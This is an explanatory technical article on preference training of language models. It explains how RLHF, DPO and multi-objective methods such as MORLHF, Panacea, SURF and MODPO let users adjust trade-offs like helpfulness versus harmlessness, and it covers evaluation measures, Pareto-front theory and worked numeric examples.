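# Language models whose preference trade-offs users can adjust after training

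## How preference training fixes a model's behaviour, and what users could adjust

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency. They then train it on people's judgements about which of several answers is better. This stage, called preference training, determines how much detail the model offers, how readily it refuses a request and whether it jokes. In the standard form, developers merge all the judgements into one ranking of answers and train the model towards it, so every user starts from the same balance of qualities.

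A newer group of methods lets users adjust part of that balance without further training. Users specify how much each quality should count, or what level of it an answer should reach. Researchers judge these methods by their controllability (many papers call it steerability), meaning how reliably the model's behaviour changes in the direction and by the amount the user asked for. Consumer products such as ChatGPT offer some related settings.

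### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older of the two standard procedures. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons. Comparisons also suit human raters better than marks out of ten, because people assign absolute scores inconsistently (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

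From these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties two scores to the chance that a rater prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance. A lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss

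$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score and close to zero when the preferred answer is well ahead. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Anyone can add a constant to every score without changing the loss, and Ouyang and colleagues used that freedom to shift the scale until the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

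In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL term measures how much the probabilities the two assign to answers differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Without the penalty, the model would start to produce kinds of answer on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or would repeat a handful of high-scoring replies. The procedure worked well enough to become standard. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

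### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs several models in memory and a delicate reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model. They start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which is the reference model reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

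The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

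$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $s(y)$ serves as a reward. Its log-ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began, and $\beta$ scales it. The loss compares $s$ for the preferred answer with $s$ for the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a predicted chance that the rater chose $y_w$, and the negative logarithm gives a confident wrong prediction a large loss. The loss has no separate KL term because the comparison with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already includes the constraint, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the step is larger when the model currently orders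 the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. In their tests, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue.

Both procedures produce a model tuned to a single reward function. Users can still write a different prompt, but they have no access to the judgements behind the reward or the trade-offs that resulted from them.

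### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes one underlying score for each answer and treats disagreement as noise around it. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. To save money, the project gave most comparisons to only one contractor, so the data could not show where a second would have chosen differently. An earlier OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reported significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task alike and tried to be consistent. Some disagreement comes from carelessness and some from people wanting different things, but the training loss does not distinguish between them.

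In an invented example, a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest above the front door, and raters compare three answers: full instructions without caveats, instructions with safety warnings, and a bare recommendation to call a pest controller. Half the raters want completeness. They choose the full instructions over the version with warnings 60 per cent of the time, and the version with warnings over the bare recommendation 95 per cent of the time. The other half want caution, and their choices are the mirror image. The version with warnings is neither group's favourite, but in the pooled data it beats each of the other answers 67.5 per cent of the time (the average of 40 and 95), while those two tie. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore scores it $\ln(0.675/0.325) \approx 0.73$ higher than both. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a reference model that gave all three answers equal probability, the fully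 trained model writes the version with warnings about 95 per cent of the time. If raters see every pair equally often, that answer keeps the top score until one group supplies more than roughly 85 per cent of the labels.

Many users might accept this compromise, but a small change in the numbers produces a worse result. Suppose each group feels strongly about its favourite and is nearly indifferent between the other two, so that the 95 and the 60 are swapped. The version with warnings now wins only 32.5 per cent of its comparisons, and the two extremes tie for the top score. The trained model then gives each extreme about 49 per cent of the time, regardless of who is asking.

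Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning a model to the average rater may not be desirable where raters disagree, and that no single system can suit everyone's preferences at once. They suggested conditioning models on the preferences of particular groups as one way forward. In their own project, they decided in advance what to prioritise when a request pitted helpfulness against harm. They put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

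### Objectives, weights and the Pareto front

To pass such decisions to users, researchers split the single judgement into objectives. An objective is one dimension of preference, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. Raters judge each objective separately, as they did for BeaverTails, a dataset with one set of judgements on helpfulness and another on harmlessness, and developers fit one reward model to each. The user's wishes enter as a weight vector $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$, non-negative numbers that sum to one. Weighted-sum training then maximises

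$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

which is the RLHF objective with a weighted sum in place of the single reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set the problem up in this way, on the ground that a single reward model can represent only the average rater. With all the weight on one objective, the result is a specialist model.

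The aim is to offer a range of models or settings, each as good as possible for some user's preferences. One result dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable results that no other attainable result dominates. If the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, a user at any point on the front can gain more of one only by losing some of the other. Below the front, a user could have more of one without losing any of the other. The front's shape determines which of its points can be found by maximising a weighted sum of the objectives.

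### One training run for each weighting

The most direct way to support many weightings is to train a separate model for each. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) runs the whole reinforcement learning stage once for each weight vector, optimizing the weighted sum of rewards, and stores the resulting models for the user to pick from. Later work compares its methods with MORLHF because each MORLHF model is trained for exactly one weighting.

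Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used MORLHF to train the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on BeaverTails eleven times, moving from pure harmlessness to pure helpfulness in steps of 0.1. The eleven runs took 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor, a little over nine hours each. Their own method, a conditioned model (one model that reads the weights as part of its input), took 8.95 hours in total. With MORLHF, covering every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 would take 66 runs for three objectives and 1,001 for five. Experimenters therefore test MORLHF at fewer settings. For example, He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, tested their own conditioned model at eleven settings and MORLHF at five.

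The MORLHF models don't mark an upper limit either, because each run only approximates the best model for its weights. Zhou and colleagues point out that conflicting objectives make reinforcement learning even less stable. A method that needs less compute can therefore beat MORLHF in an experiment and still fall well short of the true Pareto front.

### Three meanings of "0.7 helpful"

A user who sets helpfulness to 0.7 could mean any of three things, and published methods differ in which of them they implement.

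The number may be a weight, meaning how much a quality matters. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3, the model should make the weighted total as high as it can. How helpful the answer is then depends on the trade-offs that the request allows. Lee and colleagues train their model to treat the numbers as weights, using prompts that begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

Users may instead set a target score, a level that the answer should reach and not overshoot. According to Lee and colleagues, Rewards-in-Context, which writes a desired score for each objective into the prompt, works this way, as does Controllable Preference Optimization. A target for helpfulness does not set a level of harmlessness, so the user has to set a second target for that or accept whatever level results.

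The third possibility is a direction in the space of rewards. A user who chooses the pair (0.7, 0.3) is asking for helpfulness and harmlessness in a ratio of seven to three. On a plot of the two rewards, the answer should lie on the ray from the origin through that point, as far out as the model can get.

The wasps' nest example shows how much these readings can differ. Suppose reward models give four possible answers the following invented scores between 0 and 1. No answer dominates another.

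| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum (0.7, 0.3) | Chosen if 0.7 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, no caveats | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.754 | a direction (0.91 to 0.39 is 7 to 3) |
| Instructions with safety warnings | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.775 | a weight |
| Outline, then advice to call a pest controller | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.715 | a target score |
| Advice to call a pest controller only | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.495 | none of these |

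He and colleagues use a small simulation to show the difference between treating a preference as a weight and treating it as a direction. A fisherman spends each of 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood and succeeds half the time, so the two yields add up to about 100 however he divides his time. If a preference of 0.7 for wood is a direction, he should aim for 70 pieces of wood and 30 fish. If it is a weight, wood is the better choice at every step, and the best total is 100 pieces of wood and no fish. In their runs, one objective tended to crowd out the other when training used the weighted sum.

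Multi-Objective Control (MOC), a method for language models, uses the same preference vector in three ways. It weights the objectives by the vector, penalises the distance between the vector and the scores obtained, and measures the results as angles in its evaluation. The penalty uses rescaled scores, where 1.0 is the running average and 0.5 is one standard deviation. If a user requested 0.7 for helpfulness, the penalty alone would therefore pull helpfulness to 0.6 standard deviations below average. However, the weighted sum pulls helpfulness upward, and the penalty applies only once the mean squared error exceeds 0.1. Users are unlikely to guess from the number 0.7 that it works this way.

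All three readings depend on the units of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that preference data determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding that constant doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the answers, but it moves the zero from which a target or a direction starts. Weighted sums are instead sensitive to the scale of each reward. If every harmlessness score in the table were three times as large, the order of answers on that objective would stay the same, but the weights 0.7 and 0.3 would now select the outline. Developers therefore have to choose a scale before the user's number has a definite meaning, and Rewards-in-Context requires the range of each reward in advance.

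### How researchers measure the results

Most experiments run a model at several settings and plot the average reward-model scores for each setting as one point. Three measures then describe the points.

Hypervolume is the size of the region that the points dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives, it is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from the reference point to each result, counting any overlap once. The four answers in the table cover 0.70, measured from zero. The instructions with warnings cover 0.51 alone, so a model that gave this one answer at every setting would still have 73 per cent of the hypervolume of a model that offered all four. A model whose answers score well can therefore have a high hypervolume even if users cannot adjust its behaviour. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Lee and colleagues place theirs just below the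 worst score that any method in the comparison obtained, so adding one bad method can raise the hypervolume of all the other methods.

Kendall's tau checks order. It takes every pair of settings and asks whether the results stand in the same order as the requests:

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

where $N_c$ counts the pairs in the right order, $N_d$ those in the wrong order, and $n$ is the number of settings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal. He and colleagues order the results by their angle as seen from a reference point. The size of each step plays no role, so a model can put every setting in the right order and still barely change. If helpfulness crept from 0.500 to 0.510 over eleven settings while harmlessness slipped by as much, tau would be a perfect 1.

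Spread, as He and colleagues measure it, is the mean distance between all pairs of points, with one point for each setting. It shows how much a model's behaviour changes across the settings, but not whether it changes in order or evenly. Eleven points at equal intervals along a line of length 1 have a mean distance of 0.40. A model with only two behaviours, one at each end of that line, scores 0.55 if the lower five settings produce one and the upper six produce the other, even though its user cannot adjust it gradually.

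The measures disagree in practice. He and colleagues report results for the trade-off between humour and helpfulness. Rewarded Soups blends the parameters of specialist models.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Mean pairwise distance | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.439 | 14.176 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 1.260 | 6.692 |
| MORLHF | 1.00 | 1.057 | 6.769 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 1.005 | 6.100 |

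Rewarded Soups puts every pair in the right order but has the smallest spread. Rewards-in-Context has a wider spread but puts about six of its 55 pairs in the wrong order. Three methods tie on tau for this pair of objectives, although He and colleagues write that MOC significantly outperforms all the baselines on that measure. MORLHF's score is based on five settings, or ten pairs.

Lee and colleagues use three further measures, all based on the weighted sum. The inner product is a model's average weighted score across all settings, using the weights requested in each. The minimum scalarised return is the lowest of those scores, and the preference gap is the difference between the highest and the lowest. They caution that a small gap may mean that the model serves all users equally well or that it ignores the weights. The inner product has a similar weakness, because answers that are better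 on every objective raise it even if they don't reflect the user's weights.

All six measures depend on the reward models' scores. He and colleagues use those scores as a stand-in for people's ratings and concede that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. The measures also miss side effects, meaning changes in a dimension that the user did not ask to change, unless someone scores that dimension too. For example, if answers become less accurate as the humour setting goes up, a plot of humour against helpfulness may not show it.

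## Theory: what changing the weights can and cannot achieve

When a model responds badly to a change of weights, the cause may be the reward models, the training or weighting itself. To isolate the effect of weighting, we can calculate what would happen if every score were correct and training found the exact optimum. Even then, changing the weights does not always have the effect a user would expect.

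### The best model for a given weighting

For one prompt, with the KL divergence written out as an average over the model's own answers, weighted-sum training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[w\cdot r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big], \qquad w\cdot r = w_1r_1+\dots+w_nr_n$$

Now take the candidate

$$\pi_w(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{w\cdot r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

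where $Z_w(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $w\cdot r = \beta\log(\pi_w/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_w$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$\beta\log Z_w(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi_w$ is the single best model for these weights. DPO starts from the same solution, but with a single reward instead of a weighted one. Lee and colleagues call $\pi_w$ a tilted distribution because it shifts the reference model's probabilities towards answers with a high weighted score.

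For any two answers the formula gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_w(y_1|x)}{\pi_w(y_2|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,w\cdot\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Equal steps in a weight therefore produce equal steps in the log-odds between two answers. But if all scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, no weighting can multiply the odds between two answers by more than $e^2$, about 7.4. So a kind of answer that the reference model writes once in a million times will stay rare at every setting.

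$Z_w$ cannot be computed by summing over every possible answer, but it can be estimated from samples. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimates the best attainable trade-off between a single reward and the KL divergence by reweighting samples from the base model alone. On a safety task and a summarisation task, about a thousand samples per prompt were enough over most of the range. A small KL penalty requires more samples, because a few high-scoring ones then dominate the estimate. The same reweighting would work for a weighted reward, so developers could in principle check how far a trained model falls short of the best attainable trade-off.

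### Three answers to one request

Suppose a user asks for help with a wedding speech, and the reference model gives three answers a probability of one third each. Answer A is a string of jokes and scores 1 for humour and 0 for helpfulness. Answer B is a plain outline and scores 0 and 1. Answer C is an outline with a few mild jokes and scores 0.4 on both. With a finite set of answers the formula is easy to compute:

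| Weight on humour | A, β = 0.5 | B, β = 0.5 | C, β = 0.5 | A, β = 0.1 | B, β = 0.1 | C, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.290 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| 0.6 | 0.427 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 0.8 | 0.571 | 0.172 | 0.257 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 1.0 | 0.696 | 0.094 | 0.210 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Moving the weight towards humour makes the jokes more likely and the plain outline less likely, as intended. But answer C has a weighted score of 0.4 at every setting, while at least one of A and B always scores 0.5 or more, so C is never the most likely answer. Its probability is also always below the one in three it had before training.

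With equal weights, the probability of C is $1/(1+2e^{0.1/\beta})$, which falls to 0.063 at $\beta = 0.05$ and to 0.003 at $\beta = 0.02$. As the penalty shrinks, a user who sets the control to the middle gets all jokes half the time and no jokes the other half.

Whether that is a failure depends on what the user meant. A user who generates many speeches and cares about the average may be content, but one who wants some humour and some help in each speech might judge an answer by the lower of its two scores. By that measure, A and B score 0 and C scores 0.4. The untrained reference model averages 0.133. Training with equal weights at $\beta = 0.5$ lowers the average to 0.116, and stronger optimisation brings it close to zero.

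### The optimum as a product of specialists

The ideal specialist for objective $i$ is $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$. Raise each specialist's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiply them:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{w_1+\dots+w_n}\exp\!\Big(\frac{w\cdot r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The weights sum to one, so the reference model appears once and the right-hand side is $\pi_w$ before normalisation. Developers who have one specialist per objective therefore already have, in principle, the best model for every weighting. The identity requires all specialists to share the same reference model and $\beta$. Any error in a specialist's log-probabilities enters the product in proportion to that specialist's weight.

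The identity holds for whole answers. Language models write one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and combining the specialists' next-token probabilities in the same way gives a different result. For a text so far $h$ and a next token $a$, the exact rule is

$$\pi_w(a|h)\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(a|h)^{w_i}\;\times\;\sum_{c}\prod_i \pi_i(c\,|\,h,a)^{w_i}$$

where $c$ runs over all the ways the answer could continue after $a$. The token-by-token rule drops the sum. That sum equals 1 if the specialists would continue identically, and it is smaller the more their continuations differ. Leaving it out makes the model too likely to choose a token after which the specialists diverge.

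In the wedding speech example, suppose answers A and B start with the same token and C starts with another. At $\beta = 0.5$, the humour specialist gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.696, 0.094 and 0.210, and the helpfulness specialist swaps the values for A and B. Both specialists therefore give the shared first token a probability of 0.790. With equal weights, the token-by-token rule also gives it 0.790, then chooses evenly between A and B. This leaves C, the compromise answer, with 0.210 instead of the correct 0.290, a loss of more than a quarter. The error arises because the rule omits a factor that is 0.648 for the shared first token and 1 for C's. Multi-objective decoding, which combines specialists during generation, relies on a token-level approximation of this kind, and merging the specialists' parameters is a cruder approximation.

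### Do weighted sums miss parts of the Pareto front?

Answer C illustrates an old objection to weighted sums, which is that maximising them can miss points on the Pareto front. None of the three answers dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front of single answers. But on a plot of humour against helpfulness, C lies below the straight line from A to B. Maximising a weighted sum is like moving a straight line outward until it last touches an attainable point, and here that point is always A or B, whatever the weights. If C had scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would have been above the line from A to B, and any weight on humour between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it.

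*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), a study of fair decision rules, objects that the weighted sums used in an earlier method cannot identify policies in the non-convex regions of the front, whereas a Tchebycheff method can. Tchebycheff methods minimize the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its ideal value. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) raises the same objection about editing neural networks to meet requirements. In its bias-mitigation experiment, however, a search method that does not assume convexity produced a front much like the one from weighted sums, though it covered the front with fewer weight vectors.

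Supporters of weighted sums reply that a language model samples its answers at random. A model that writes A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on each objective, which beats C's 0.4 on both. If such mixtures count as attainable, so does every point on the line from A to B, and C is no longer on the front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result for reinforcement learning, which holds only for policies that may act at random. The attainable averages then form a convex region, one without dents, and weighted sums can find every policy on the front, at least in the weak sense that no other policy is better on all objectives at once.

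*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to language models and trains a single model for all weightings. The proof that this model can recover the whole front starts from the fact that any two models can be mixed by choosing between them at random, which makes the set of attainable results convex. Every point on the edge of a convex set has a straight line that touches the set there without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights that select the point. Training over all weight vectors therefore covers almost the entire front.

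The second step needs a correction, but the conclusion still holds. Zhong and colleagues state that a mixture scores exactly the average of its components, for both the RLHF objective and DPO. This is true for average rewards, but with a KL penalty the mixture scores at least the average, because its divergence is never larger than the average of the two divergences. On the DPO loss, a mixture can do worse than the average, but a normalised product of the two models, like the product of specialists above, does at least as well as the average.

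The objection therefore holds for single answers, although the reply holds for averages. Researchers plot averages, usually over many prompts, which cannot show what an individual user receives. A model could write only jokes for half the prompts and only outlines for the other half and still produce a smooth, convex front. Zhong and colleagues report convex fronts and note that they agree with the theory, but such fronts can occur whether the model compromises in every answer or in none.

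No choice of weights will produce a compromise every time here, so a user who wants that needs a different reward. Zhong and colleagues adapt the Tchebycheff rule to RLHF by scoring each answer separately as $-\max_i w_i(z_i - r_i)$, where $z_i$ is the highest possible reward on objective $i$. With equal weights and $z_i = 1$, answers A and B score −0.5 and C scores −0.3. The best model then writes C 43 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 79 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 29 and 16 per cent under the weighted sum. The general definition given by Zhong and colleagues instead takes the maximum over average scores, which would favour the mixture of A and B again. They found the rule less suitable for RLHF than for DPO, because the highest possible reward is hard to determine in practice.

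### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps in behaviour

A control that can reach every point on the front is still hard to use if most of those points fall within a small part of its range. In the table for $\beta = 0.1$, moving the weight on humour from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability of the all-jokes answer by 36 percentage points, while moving it from 0.9 to 1.0 raises it by less than half a point.

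Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, explain this unevenness. With a KL penalty, they show, the best model for each weighting is unique and sweeping the weights reaches the entire front, where each objective now means a reward minus the penalty. They then compute how fast the result moves along that front as the weight changes. For two objectives and a finite set of answers, their formula amounts to

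$$v(w_1) = \frac{\sqrt{w_1^2+(1-w_1)^2}}{\beta}\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(r_1-r_2)$$

where the variance measures how much the difference between the two scores varies among the answers that the model currently gives. In the middle of the range the model still alternates between jokes and outlines, so the variance is large. Near the ends it has nearly settled on one answer and there is little left to shift. At $\beta = 0.1$ the speed at a weight of 0.5 is about 27 times the speed at 0.8. At $\beta = 0.5$ the two speeds differ by only 4 per cent. Strong optimisation thus improves the average scores and makes the control coarser.

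The remedy is to let the user choose a position along the front, say 30 per cent of the way from one end, and have the system look up the weight that leads there. Where no formula gives the speed at which results move along the front as the weight changes, SURF estimates it. It trains at evenly spaced weights, measures the gaps between neighbouring results, moves the weights towards the widest gaps and repeats.

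Jiang and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, trading summary quality against faithfulness to the post. They compared six weightings chosen by SURF with six evenly spaced ones, using the same training budget. The standard deviation of the gaps, as a share of the average gap, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Hypervolume rose slightly, from 3.76 to 4.03, but test batches varied too much to rule out chance. The longest gap was 5.9 times the shortest with even weights and 2.9 times with SURF, but the second figure has a standard deviation of 5.4 because each batch contained only 64 prompts.

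Recalibration cannot lengthen a Pareto front that is short to begin with. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. For harmlessness and helpfulness the figure was 26 per cent, so gaining on one usually meant losing on the other. For one pair of summarisation rewards it was 44 per cent. On that pair, their own method gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even MORLHF's outputs varied only slightly. If some answers score well on both objectives, every weighting leads to them and users have little to adjust.

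### When one model cannot represent every trade-off

The proof in *Panacea* assumes that the model can reach the best possible value of the weighted objective for every weight vector, and that it can represent any probability distribution over answers. Zhong and colleagues call both assumptions easy to satisfy, citing the strong representational ability of large language models. But that ability concerns what a large network could represent if all its parameters were trainable, whereas Panacea freezes the original network and trains a small add-on. The add-on uses the same matrices for every weighting, and the user's weights enter each layer as one number per objective. Lee and colleagues are more cautious and call closure under mixing an idealisation for any single model.

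The old objection applies again if a model cannot form the mixtures. For example, a model might be so limited that it can only learn to always write A, always write B or always write C. The even mixture of A and B is then unavailable, so nothing attainable dominates C, yet no weighting selects C. Sampling settings can have a similar effect in a fully capable model. Some applications return only the most probable text so that results are repeatable. In the example, this removes C at every weighting and makes the output change abruptly at a weighting of 0.5 instead of gradually.

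Using one network for all weightings adds another kind of error. Lee and colleagues analyse the extreme case, a model that receives the weights as input but whose output does not depend on them. The best such a model can do is produce the tilted distribution for the average of the weight vectors used in training. If those were spread evenly over two objectives, everyone who asks for a wedding speech gets the probabilities for equal weights, including a person who set humour to 1. That person gets the all-jokes answer 35 per cent of the time instead of 70. Zhong and colleagues derive the same averaging for standard preference training on labels from raters with different weights, so a conditioned model that fails completely behaves like a standard one.

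Real conditioned models fall between this extreme and the ideal. Lee and colleagues divide the shortfall at a given weighting into the part caused by sharing one model, which includes imperfect training, and the part caused by the KL penalty. Their optimality result for the method applies only to the extent that the total shortfall is small at every weighting, which cannot be proved for a particular network.

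### When rewards have different scales

A short calculation shows exactly how the scale of a reward affects the result. Suppose the helpfulness reward in the example comes from a model whose scores are $c$ times as large. The weighted sum can be rearranged as

$$w_1r_1 + w_2\,c\,r_2 = (w_1+cw_2)\,\big(w_1'r_1+w_2'r_2\big), \qquad w_1'=\frac{w_1}{w_1+cw_2},\quad w_2'=\frac{cw_2}{w_1+cw_2}$$

Rescaling one reward therefore changes two things. The effective weights become $w'$, and the effective penalty becomes $\beta/(w_1+cw_2)$.

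A factor of five is realistic. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores of their own reward models differed by that factor from those of a publicly released one, and they multiplied the outputs by five to make them match. With $c = 5$, equal weights act like weights of 0.17 and 0.83 with a penalty a third as strong. At $\beta = 0.5$ the model then gives the plain outline 92 per cent of the time. Setting the humour weight to 0.83 restores the balance, but the penalty is still weaker than intended, so C's probability is 0.264 instead of 0.290.

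The Bradley–Terry model gives reward models trained on comparisons a unit of sorts, which reflects how consistently raters judge. If raters agree about which answer is less harmful 95 per cent of the time and about which is funnier 60 per cent of the time, the typical score gap is 2.9 points for harmlessness and 0.4 for humour. Equal weights then favour harmlessness by a factor of about seven, whatever the user cares about. Rule-based rewards have no common unit. In Panacea's experiments, the conciseness reward was at most four points and fell by one for every 50 tokens beyond a threshold.

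Unequal scales can even reverse the effect of a control. Suppose the model chooses between a good speech, which scores 1 for humour and 5 for helpfulness, and a poor one, which scores 0 on both, and that the reference model produces them with equal probability. With $\beta = 0.5$ and all the weight on helpfulness, the best model writes the good speech 99.995 per cent of the time. With all the weight on humour, it does so only 88 per cent of the time, because the smaller reward shifts it less from the reference model. Raising the humour weight from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the average humour score from 1.00 to 0.88.

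The optimum does satisfy a weaker guarantee. Write $J(w)$ for the list of average scores at weighting $w$. Each model is the best for its own weights, so it does at least as well there as the model for any other weighting $v$. Writing out that comparison once for $w$ and once for $v$ and adding the two makes the penalty terms cancel, which leaves

$$(w-v)\cdot\big(J(w)-J(v)\big)\ge 0$$

With two objectives, the humour score minus the helpfulness score never falls when weight shifts from helpfulness to humour. In the speech example, this difference rises from −4.0 to −3.5. The humour score itself may rise or fall.

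Developers can divide each reward by its typical spread or map it onto the range from 0 to 1. They have to measure the spread or range first, and it may change as training moves the model towards unusual answers. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem when choosing which weightings to train on by replacing the scores with approximate ranks within each batch, so that an objective with larger numbers does not dominate. They still train the language model itself on the raw weighted scores.

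### A DPO loss for a weighted reward

The closed-form optimum also leads to a way of training for a chosen weighting without reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues call it Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO). It needs comparisons for one objective, number $k$, and reward models for the others. Start from the relation between the weighted reward and its best model, and solve for the reward on objective $k$:

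$$r_k = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta\log Z_w - \sum_{i\neq k}w_ir_i\Big]$$

When this expression enters the Bradley–Terry loss for the comparisons on objective $k$, the term with $Z_w$ cancels, as it does in DPO. With $s(y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as before, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{s(y_w)-s(y_l)-m}{w_k}\Big)\Big], \qquad m=\sum_{i\ne k}w_i\big(r_i(x,y_w)-r_i(x,y_l)\big)$$

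Here $y_w$ is still the answer that the rater preferred on objective $k$, and the subscript does not refer to the weights. The margin $m$ is the preferred answer's weighted lead over the rejected answer on the other objectives. For example, if objective $k$ is humor and the funnier answer is less helpful, $m$ is negative, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller increase in the funnier answer's probability. When all the weight is on objective $k$, the margin is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

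In the example, suppose the comparisons are about humour and a rater prefers A to B. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the helpfulness margin is −0.2. Ideal training brings the quantity inside $\sigma$ to 1, the true difference in humour, so $s(\text{A})-s(\text{B})$ must be $0.8-0.2 = 0.6$. Dividing by $\beta = 0.5$ gives log-odds of 1.2, or odds of 3.3 to 1, which matches the ratio of 0.571 to 0.172 in the table. With equal weights, the required difference is zero, so the two answers remain equally likely.

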